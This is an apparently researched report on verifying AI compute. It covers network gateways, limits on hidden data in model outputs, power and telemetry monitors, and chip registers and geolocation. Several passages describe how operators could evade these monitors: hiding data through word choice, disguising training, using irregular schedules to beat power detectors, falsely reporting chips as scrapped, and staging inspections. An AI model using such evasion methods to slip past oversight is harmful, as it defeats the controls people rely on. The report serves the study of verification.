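Putting more tokens in each message would save space. It would also protect users, because a single token, like any short record, is easy to guess from its hash. The paper therefore suggests at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for every hundred packets.

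The design assumes that all traffic passes through the gateway, so guards, cameras and sensors have to rule out hidden cables and radio links. It also assumes that the cluster mainly serves a language model to outside customers. Others have to do the reruns and make the legal judgement. The design does not limit hidden data coming in, because users can type whatever they like.

It is probably impossible to completely close every other route for data to leave the cluster. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out the 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years. Hidden work could still go undetected if its result were very short, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. To catch that work, a verifier would also have to account for the chips'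 working time.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated its packet processing in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that reach that speed, but they assumed that one party could be trusted with the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would still need testing by people who try to defeat it.

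### How much an answer can hide

Even with clean headers and fixed timing, a prover could hide data in its model's answers, for example by choosing slightly different words. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes limiting this by measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output.

Suppose the rerun gives probability p to the token that actually left the cluster. The unexplained information in that token is

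log₂(1 ÷ p) bits

A token with a probability of 1 in the rerun counts as 0 bits, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand counts as about 10 bits. The verifier adds up the bits for the whole answer and rejects any answer whose total exceeds a limit S. Every answer that passes therefore has a probability of at least 1 in 2ˢ. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2ˢ different answers can pass, and choosing among them conveys at most S bits.

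The table applies this to an answer of 1,000 tokens from a model that knows about 150,000 tokens.

| What the rerun can predict | Unexplained bits per token | Room for hidden data in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; every token is equally likely | 17.2 | About 2,150 bytes |
| The right token has a 99% probability, and ten others share the remaining 1% | 0.11 on average | About 14 bytes |
| Every token exactly | 0 | None |

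In the middle row, an honest prover's answer would contain about ten unexpected tokens. If a prover changed 200 tokens to carry a message, the total would rise from about 114 bits to about 2,000, far above any sensible limit.

Small remainders add up on a large cluster. Cankaya and colleagues derive a remainder of about 0.1 bits per token from experiments by Rinberg and colleagues. If the prover controls every answer, a service with 200,000 chips at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to move the 2-terabyte model in less than five days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1 kilobit a day.

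An upload limit alone would not solve this. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report in a summary of their work that Anthropic already limits uploads to slow the theft of model weights. But a large service now produces about a terabyte of output a day, and the developer cannot easily restrict the answers that its customers pay for. Exact replay, which Cankaya demonstrated for inference, would remove the remaining unexplained information. Fixing the gateway's largest known weakness therefore depends more on progress with reruns than on the gateway itself. The system for measuring unexplained information is still a design, with a prototype planned.

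### Showing that a cluster is not training

An accurate prediction shows that the declared program produced the output, but not whether that program was serving a model or training one. The verifier could read the code to find out, but developers want to keep their code secret, and a dishonest developer could disguise what the code does.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to test whether a data centre's work is compartmentalised without reading its code. The data centre commits to a frozen model and the software that runs it. Its work is compartmentalised if its traffic can be divided into pairs of small inputs and small outputs, and each output can be computed from its input and the frozen model with limited compute. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the data centre must reproduce them within those limits. The limits apply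 to any program, so the verifier only needs to see the commitments, the input and output sizes, and the compute available for the rerun.

Serving a model should pass easily. A request with a million tokens of text is about 2 megabytes, and answering it with the model in the three-cluster example would take roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training that model took 18.4 trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 18 million times as much input and 10 million times as much compute.

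A developer might try to pass off each training step as a separate answer. But a step needs the weights and running averages left by the previous step, which take up about 14 terabytes for this model. Only the frozen model may carry over between answers, so the 14 terabytes, 7 million times the size of the request, would have to arrive as input. One of the paper's authors estimates that any large training run would exceed the limit on data, compute or both by a factor of at least a million. Even if better compression reduced the data a thousandfold, the gap would still be large.

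The argument is less convincing for reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer whose model attempts problems on the 95% of its chips under verification, while the other 5% secretly adjust the weights. Each attempt would look like an ordinary answer because the model generates both in the same way.

Freezing the model helps against this because the developer would have to load new weights after each adjustment. The verifier could limit how often the cluster loads a new model and require approval each time. It would also have to limit incoming data, because a compressed change to the weights can be much smaller than the model. The developer could still use an approved model's answers to train another model elsewhere, and the verifier would have to find the hidden chips to prevent that.

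A rule that machines keep no data between answers is also difficult to enforce. A verifier can wipe a machine by filling its memory with random data, then ask for random parts of that data back to check that no room remains for anything else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, but hours for their solid-state drives. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing such wipes.

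### Limiting traffic instead of analysing it

A verifier could avoid reruns by making the network too slow for training. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into "pods", each just large enough to serve one copy of the largest permitted model. In its main example, a pod is a rack of 72 chips. A device limits each pod's traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Another device sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods cannot contact one another directly.

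The design targets models too large for one pod to hold. Training a model with 60 trillion weights, about ten times the assumed size of current frontier models, would need the memory of at least 36 pods. The pods would constantly need to pass intermediate results to one another over slow links, and random routing would send most of those results to the wrong pod. Lucid Computing estimates that training would need at least 350 times as many chip-hours as on an ordinary cluster, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

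These are engineering estimates from an appendix that an AI research tool generated, and the company has not yet built the system or had anyone attack it. Raising the limit shrinks the slowdown proportionally, so a limit of 10 gigabits per second would reduce it from 350-fold to 35-fold. According to the appendix, an operator who could choose which pods share a router might also reduce the slowdown to about 25-fold. The proposed remedy is for auditors to regularly reassign pods at random.

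Smaller models are a more serious gap. The model in the three-cluster example has 1 trillion weights, so its full training state would fit in the roughly 30 terabytes of fast memory in one pod. Lucid Computing leaves such models to a later phase with reruns, but expects the limits to stop a run from spreading efficiently over many pods. That may be too optimistic, because with the compression that Covenant-72B used, a pod could send one update for this model, about 27 gigabytes, in less than four minutes. Random routing would also matter less, because every pod needs the same merged update. The main obstacle would be that low-communication training gets less efficient as the number of model copies grows, and a run with 55,000 chips would need more than 700 pods, each training its own copy.

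The three approaches ask for different things from operators.

| | Gateway with reruns | Compartmentalisation | Traffic limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier checks | Whether declared work explains random pieces of traffic | Whether random outputs need little input and compute | How much data moves and whether routing is random |
| What it could reveal or prevent | Any hidden work with sizeable results | Frontier training | Training of models much larger than a pod |
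| Main burden | Storing traffic and making work repeatable | Repeatable work and no memory between answers | Reorganising the cluster and running software tools outside the pods |
| State in 2026 | Design and a software simulation | Protocols on paper | Design; the company is working on a first version |

Traffic limits seem the quickest measure to install, since they use ordinary network equipment and reveal neither weights nor user data. They could be used first, while the tools for reruns mature. But they suit only clusters that have promised not to train large models. The same is true of compartmentalisation, because even a declared training run would fail that check by design.

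### Two clusters training one model

Suppose clusters A and B from the example have different operators, who openly train one model across both in parallel for 60 days. If the clusters exchange updates after every step at 16 bits per weight, each sends about 116 gigabytes per second. This is nearly three times the traffic that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for their service with 100,000 chips, even including its wasteful packaging. If the clusters exchange updates every 500 steps, each sends an average of 0.23 gigabytes per second, well within what the gateway should handle.

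The larger difficulty is verifying what the updates contain. A rerun can predict almost all of an answer, which is a short piece of text, but an update to this model is a list of a trillion numbers. If differences between chips kept a rerun from confirming the last bit of each number, every update could hide 125 gigabytes of data. Sixteen updates could then hide a second model of the same size, and the 500-step version involves 600 exchanges. Exact replay would prevent this. Without it, the operators could agree to round each number to the precision that a rerun can confirm, and the gateways could enforce the rounding.

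*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* considers two ways to monitor training. The verifier can draw a boundary around all the machines in a run and watch only the links that cross it, or it can tap the much faster links inside. Recording everything on the faster links would be too expensive, so the verifier would probably have to sample light from randomly chosen fibres. If a run spans two sites, a single boundary would have to include the cable between them, which may be hundreds of kilometres long and hard to guard.

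One proposal would give each site its own boundary and require every fingerprint that leaves one site to match a fingerprint that arrives at the other. If each fingerprint were a hash of one gigabyte, 1,200 terabytes of updates would produce 1.2 million hashes in each direction, or about 38 megabytes, which is small enough for the verifier to compare all of them instead of a sample.

Both operators would have to agree on several things before the run begins:

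- **Where to hash.** If A hashes the data before encrypting it, B has to hash it after decrypting it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a security standard for AI development, allows a protected network to span several sites if encrypted, managed connections join them. The gateways could sit at those connections.
- **What to hash.** Networks can divide the same data into packets differently each time. The operators should therefore hash numbered blocks of the update itself. The numbers also let the verifier recognise a block that A had to send twice.
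- **How long to wait.** A block that has left A should reach B within an agreed time. The deadline should allow for broken links, which happen to honest operators too.
- **What to keep.** Each operator has to store the updates or be able to recreate them exactly. At the drive prices in the gateway paper, storing one cluster's updates would cost about €21,000 with an exchange every 500 steps, but nearly €11 million with an exchange after every step.

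If a block arrives at B without having left A, some other source has fed data into the run, possibly a hidden cluster. If a block leaves A but never reaches B, it may have gone somewhere else, or the link or a gateway may have failed. The verifier could not tell from the hashes alone which operator was at fault, so both would need to keep fault reports and let inspectors examine their equipment.

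Matching fingerprints show that B received what A sent, but not that nobody copied the data on the way. A hidden cluster that listened to the link could follow the model's training, although any data it tried to contribute would have no matching fingerprint. Encryption protects the link from outsiders, but not from a prover who holds the keys. A domestic regulator could solve this by having the gateways encrypt the traffic with keys that the developer and the operators never see. Rival states would probably not accept that arrangement, so they would have to guard the cable or accept the risk of copying.

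The verifier would also have to rerun samples of A's training and repeat the merges, as with any split run. If a coordinator at a third site does the merging, that site needs a gateway too, because the data leaving it will differ from the data that arrived.

All of this depends on both operators taking part. If B has no gateway, the verifier has to treat everything A sends to B as having left the monitored system. Even if the clusters exchanged data only every 500 steps, that would be 1,200 terabytes over the run, including enough information to reconstruct the model.

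## Checking declarations against power and other physical signals

A gateway can miss hidden work whose results are very short or never leave the cluster. That work still uses electricity, so a verifier can compare the energy a cluster consumed with the energy its declared work should have used. Baker and colleagues call this kind of comparison compute accounting. It is still a proposal, and the measurements supporting it come mostly from single chips.

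### From energy to hidden operations

In its simplest form, the verifier calculates

C = (E − E₀) ÷ r

where C is the number of operations the cluster performed, E the energy its meters recorded, E₀ the energy that went on anything other than arithmetic (idle chips and fans, for example) and r the energy per operation. The verifier then subtracts the declared operations from C. The highest plausible remainder is the most that the cluster could have hidden.

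Suppose cluster A from the three-cluster example declares 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations over its 60 days, and its meters record 25.9 gigawatt-hours. The other inputs below are invented too. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.)

| | Lowest total | Best estimate | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy not used for arithmetic (GWh) | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Energy per operation (picojoules) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
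| Operations performed | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations not declared | None | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

The best estimate suggests a hidden run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the operator may have hidden nothing, or as much as three times the threshold. Even the highest figure assumes that a hidden operation uses as much energy as a declared one. If the hidden work used 8-bit arithmetic at 0.5 picojoules per operation, the same spare energy would be enough for 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

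The verifier can also look for chip-hours that the declared work doesn't explain, as with the registry of chip use described earlier. Cluster A has 43.2 million chip-hours in 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the declared work needs 34.7 million, which leaves 8.5 million unexplained. An honest run that reached only 32% utilisation would use all the chip-hours, but the verifier would calculate the same gap if it assumed 40%. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a utilisation that similar clusters achieve in practice, and helping the operator to reach it.

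Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator could also hide undeclared work by claiming to recalculate results, because recalculation makes the chips perform more operations than the model needs. If cluster A's operator falsely claimed full recalculation, its declared work would account for 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 5.0 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a maximum ratio of performed to useful operations. Banning recalculation altogether would prevent this deception but make training much less efficient.

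### How much a power meter can rule out

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the error band on an Nvidia A100 chip. An operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. Within one 16-bit format, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take less energy to multiply than others. A chip with no declared work drew between 60 and 101 watts, including an allowance for meter error.

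Hidden work needs both spare energy and spare time. The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced, so an operator whose declared work takes little energy can spend the difference on something else. As a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, hidden work cannot exceed the smaller of

energy limit = u × (r₂ − r₁) ÷ r₃ + s

time limit = (1 − u) × g

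Here u is the utilisation of the declared work, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, r₃ is the energy per hidden operation, s allows for the uncertain idle power, and g is how many times faster the hidden format runs. More declared work raises the energy limit but lowers the time limit. For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, they meet at a utilisation of 42%:

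0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

A verifier with a power meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, even if they know that the declared work ran as stated. This worst case may be impossible in practice, because it combines the values most favourable to a cheater. When Kimpson and his co-authors tried to hide work without using more energy than an honest run, they managed 41%.

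The limit falls if the verifier knows more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest possible hidden share |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from rerunning it | 34% |
| The hidden work resembles one of two language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
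| The chip was busy throughout, so its idle power is less uncertain | 5.9% |

The second row also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for checking it from outside is ready to use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100%. The third row relies on an assumption about what a cheater would want. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the tests were multiplications by zero, which achieve nothing, but the researchers do not claim that all useful work uses as much energy as the two calculations they measured.

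If the 5.9% limit held for every chip in the three-cluster example, no single cluster could hide 10²⁵ operations, but the three together could hide 1.7 × 10²⁵. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their calculation from one chip to a facility, and they read the energy from the chip's own counter, not from an external meter.

### Counters inside the chip

Total energy is weak evidence of what kind of work a chip is doing, but changes in power and other signals over time can reveal it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training.

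People sometimes quote that figure as the accuracy when operators act in good faith, but the runs it is based on seem to also include disguised training. The classifier labelled all new, undisguised runs correctly when its training data included runs from the same kind of chip.

The classifier was less accurate when an operator used a disguise it had no examples of. Its accuracy averaged 92% across all the disguises, but fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest ones, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Once it had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. It also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, the more relevant case for large runs.

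False alarms would be a problem in large clusters. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of recordings that contained no training. If cluster A only served users, the classifier would wrongly flag about 900 of its 30,000 chips at any moment. A verifier would therefore have to combine evidence from many chips and longer periods.

These counters suit a cloud company that wants to know what a customer is doing, since the customer normally controls only its own software. They are much less useful for checking the cloud company itself, which could forge the readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on signed readings, protected monitoring software and counters that the operator cannot alter. As with the compute meters described earlier, these protections are still only proposals.

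### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by clamping its own sensor around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one Nvidia H200 NVL in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Their probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time, while the chip trained or served 17 language models or did other work. A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

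They also tried four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen the other three but not that one. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in power when training updates the weights raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

The developer may object to such detailed recording, because other researchers have used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. Accuracy barely fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier could record less and might learn less about the model.

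A classifier of this kind needs examples of training, including disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an alternative that needs only recordings of the declared work. The method learns the pattern of supply current that this work produces and raises an alarm when the measured current differs from it.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an H200 NVL GPU running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating answers and idling. On the test day, he inserted 188 scored episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, into declared serving. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. In separate recordings, it also detected training that ran as a second program alongside serving.

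The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, cluster A's 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain because the chip was serving for only about half an hour and was idle the rest of the time. It produced no alarms while serving, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour per chip.

An alarm means only that the work looked undeclared. The monitor's alarm was also on almost constantly during undeclared scientific-style calculations, so an inspector would still have to find out what the chip was doing.

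The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor sounded the alarm almost whenever the chip was idle, which a verifier would soon notice. The failure was worse when he used idle time to set the alarm threshold but not to teach the monitor what declared work looks like. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An operator could cause a similar failure by training a model during the recording session.

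Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training jobs to check that the alarm works. Some of these jobs should closely resemble the declared work, because a monitor that catches obvious training may still miss well-hidden training. He did not test several chips at once, a large model, or an operator who adapted to the monitor.

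### One meter for a whole building

A probe on every chip would be expensive, but training also makes a data centre's total power rise and fall in a rhythm, because thousands of chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts, but tests it only on simulated power readings.

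When no one tried to conceal the training runs, the detector identified at least 96% of them from five minutes of meter readings. It gave false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

Of the eight concealment strategies the researchers simulated, only a very irregular training schedule often worked. The strongest version hid the training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but a day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs. In a small test with real training, the irregular schedule took 93% more compute to reach the same result. A similar increase would add about $130 million to the cost of the three-cluster run.

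The search covered rhythms with one cycle every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. A step in the three-cluster run takes about 42 seconds if the clusters work in sequence, so the method as tested could miss it. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could look for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of readings.

Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the rhythm in power draw, and operators may install them for ordinary reasons, since large swings in power can cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter on the chips' side of the battery. Some honestly declared work, such as processing large batches of text, also has a regular rhythm, so a verifier that detects one should question the operator before concluding that the declaration is false.

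For training runs split across clusters, this approach has an advantage over watching network traffic. Each cluster still trains step by step, even if it exchanges updates with the others only once every 500 steps. A meter at each site could therefore detect the training, but not whether the clusters were training the same model.

The utility's meter is too slow for this if it records only hourly or quarter-hourly totals for billing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts. A utility would notice that much demand but could not tell from the amount alone that it came from AI. At a declared site, the bill is more useful as a check on the verifier's meters. If it shows far more energy use than those meters recorded for the racks and cooling, some equipment may be unmetered. Inspectors would also have to look for generators and cables that bypass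 the meters.

| Sensor | Who controls it | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software counters | The operator | Training on individual chips | The operator can forge readings | Nine kinds of chip, up to eight chips at once |
| Probe or meter in the rack | The verifier, if it can secure the sensor | Training, undeclared work and energy use | It needs access and many sensors | One H200 for the probe |
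| Fast meter for the building | The verifier | The rhythm of large training runs | Batteries can hide it and other work can imitate it | Simulated power readings |
| Billing meter | The utility | The site's total energy use | It needs the utility's cooperation and misses on-site generation | Everyday use for billing |

### From one operator's site to another's

A classifier that works at one site may fail at another, even with the same type of chip. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own H200 recordings. One detected the hidden training in all three runs where it shared the chip with serving, but labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt-reading recordings, but completely missed the training in one of the three runs. His workloads and recording equipment differed from theirs, and a verifier could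 not have predicted these results from the classifiers themselves.

**Chips.** Energy measurements on A100s of the same model agreed to within 2% to 3%, but nobody has measured the difference between chip generations in the same way. If the energy per operation estimated from a rerun on other hardware were off by 0.2 picojoules instead of the assumed 0.05, the 34% limit in the earlier table would rise to 54%. Classifiers can also be less accurate on chips they weren't trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on a single kind of consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%. Training on eight kinds of chip solved most of this problem, with at least 99% accuracy on the ninth.

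**Cooling and power supply.** Temperature affects how fast a chip runs and how much power it wastes. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that its training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A meter for the whole building also includes the power used by fans and pumps and lost in the power supply, which differs between sites. Measuring at each server avoids much of this error but requires far more equipment.

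**Job mix.** Normal activity differs between a cluster rented by one developer and a cloud company with hundreds of customers. Even the same job can look different from one day to the next. When Kimpson used recordings from about four minutes of a single run, the check wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

A verifier would therefore need to calibrate each site:

1. Run known work on a sample of every type of chip, at different temperatures and clock speeds, and measure the energy per operation and the idle power.
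2. Record every declared workload over several days, under supervision.
3. Measure how cooling, power supplies and batteries change the signal before it reaches the meter.
4. Set the alarm threshold with separate recordings of the site's declared work.
5. Test the system with known training, and repeat the calibration when the chips, firmware, cooling or declared work changes.

On a rented cluster, calibration would need both the operator, who controls access to the machines, and the developer, who supplies the declared work. It would be easiest where one developer rents a whole cluster for a few stable jobs. A general cloud company would have to record many more workloads and repeat the process whenever a customer introduced a new one.

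## Finding clusters and chips that nobody declared

A verifier can calibrate meters, tap cables and select chips for inspection only at sites it knows about. Even a large random sample cannot catch a run that uses only chips missing from the verifier's list.

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied at the time on inspecting facilities. The agency now draws on a much broader range of information about each state.

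A hidden cluster can matter without being enormous. About 7,900 chips with the same speed and utilisation as those in cluster A could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, and about 790 could perform 10²⁵.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the control of AI chips into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody monitors.

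It considers monitoring known chips feasible even if a treaty sets a very low compute limit, because inspectors can check each chip and, in the worst case, cut the power. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Building a secret factory for frontier chips is not realistic today.

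Finding hidden chips gets harder as the limit falls, since small sites resemble ordinary buildings. But if a treaty tracked all new chips, the verifier would mainly have to search for old ones when the treaty began.

That search would start with large gaps in what is known about the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified held only 15% of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further research would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Many of these may belong to small companies that publish little. But if all million were as fast as cluster A's chips and worked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

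Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because distributed training allows many sites to act as one.

### Chip registers

A register would list every AI chip by serial number, with its owner and location. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), does not yet have one. Proposals differ in detail, but a complete register would record four events.

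| Event | What the register would record | What a verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, chip type and public key | Factory output and deliveries of memory |
| Sale | Seller, buyer, destination and any export licence | Invoices, customs filings and the carrier's tracking data |
| Transfer | Old and new owner, date and new site | Separate reports from both owners |
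| Scrapping | Date, reason and proof of destruction | The dead chip and normal failure rates |

Inspectors would then compare the register with the chips on site. Suppose cluster A starts the year with 30,000 chips, receives 2,000, transfers 500 to another operator and scraps 140. It should have 31,360. If inspectors count 30,900, the operator has to account for the other 460. Inspectors should also check a random sample of serial numbers, because otherwise two operators could show them the same chips at different times.

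An operator could falsely report chips as scrapped and use them elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, cluster A would lose about 135 chips a year, so a report of 1,500 scrapped chips would need explaining. Requiring operators to hand in failed chips would make false reports harder.

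BIS's current records are a poor substitute for a register because they show how many chips a company has exported over time, but not how many are now at a given site. Only foreign data centres with a special authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Tracing sales is also difficult because chips pass through many small resellers around the world.

Inspections can be staged, too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check people's credentials, switch on the chips and have the chips produce a signed attestation, which a replica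 could not do.

A cheaper option is for the verifier to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. As with chip inspections, if smugglers had taken 1% of a country's registered chips abroad, 300 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Nobody yet uses this method for export controls. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

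A register started today would still miss older chips that their owners did not declare. A US register would also depend on other governments for information about resales abroad.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. If the reply takes t seconds, the distance d to the chip cannot be more than half of t times the signal speed v:

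d ≤ (t ÷ 2) × v

The formula halves the time because the signal travels both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to at most 100 km of distance.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, so it must be in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than signals in ordinary fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The limit would then be 750 km, which still rules out China.

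A distant chip cannot reply faster than the laws of physics allow, so a fast enough reply shows that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because network congestion or deliberate delay can make a nearby chip seem far away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device near the landmark, or takes control of the landmark.

Honest replies also take longer than the theoretical minimum, so the verifier must allow some extra time. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that each extra millisecond would let a chip be about 100 km farther away undetected. Placing landmarks close to data centres reduces this problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a chip with suitable security hardware could measure the delay itself and report only that it was in a permitted area.

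Published results vary widely in accuracy. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that timed signals between a cloud machine and 30 measurement points with known locations. The test accepted the true site and rejected 9 of 11 false ones, but the tightest limit it placed on the machine's location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. A circle that size around Singapore would include Hong Kong. In a simulation of a fast 5G mobile service, *5G CATS* detected every attempt to relay replies over 300 km of fibre.

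Developers have built a basic version of these checks for Nvidia's H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. According to the paper, the checks could start within about a year. They would not work while chips are in transit or storage, because a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply.

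### Tracking in practice and in law at the end of 2026

Nvidia already offers tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. For the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the software also checks the chips' identity cryptographically.

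Use of the software was mostly voluntary until recently. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive every user's location data. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It did not give a start date or say exactly how audits would determine where a chip is.

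According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. TechRadar reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites but has not announced any penalties.

The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

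The Act might not lead to delay-based checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version from March that would also accept "periodic on-site audits" and give the department a year to set its requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that if inspections came at predictable times, an operator could move chips before the auditors arrived. The Act covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not create a register of those in the United States.

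There are conflicting accounts of whether the chip industry considers tracking practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

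### What satellites and electricity records can reveal

If a chip is missing from every register, the verifier has to look for the building that houses it. *How to Catch a GPU* compares sites of different sizes.

| H100-class chips | Power | From above | In electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | A noticeable load, but similar to those of other industries |
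| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Similar to a large hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to many ordinary businesses |

The paper therefore puts the practical limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. It cites a program that searched a set of satellite images and found every data centre above that size but none of the four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research. Even so, the year-long hidden run described earlier would fall below the limit, because its 7,900 chips would need only about 8 megawatts.

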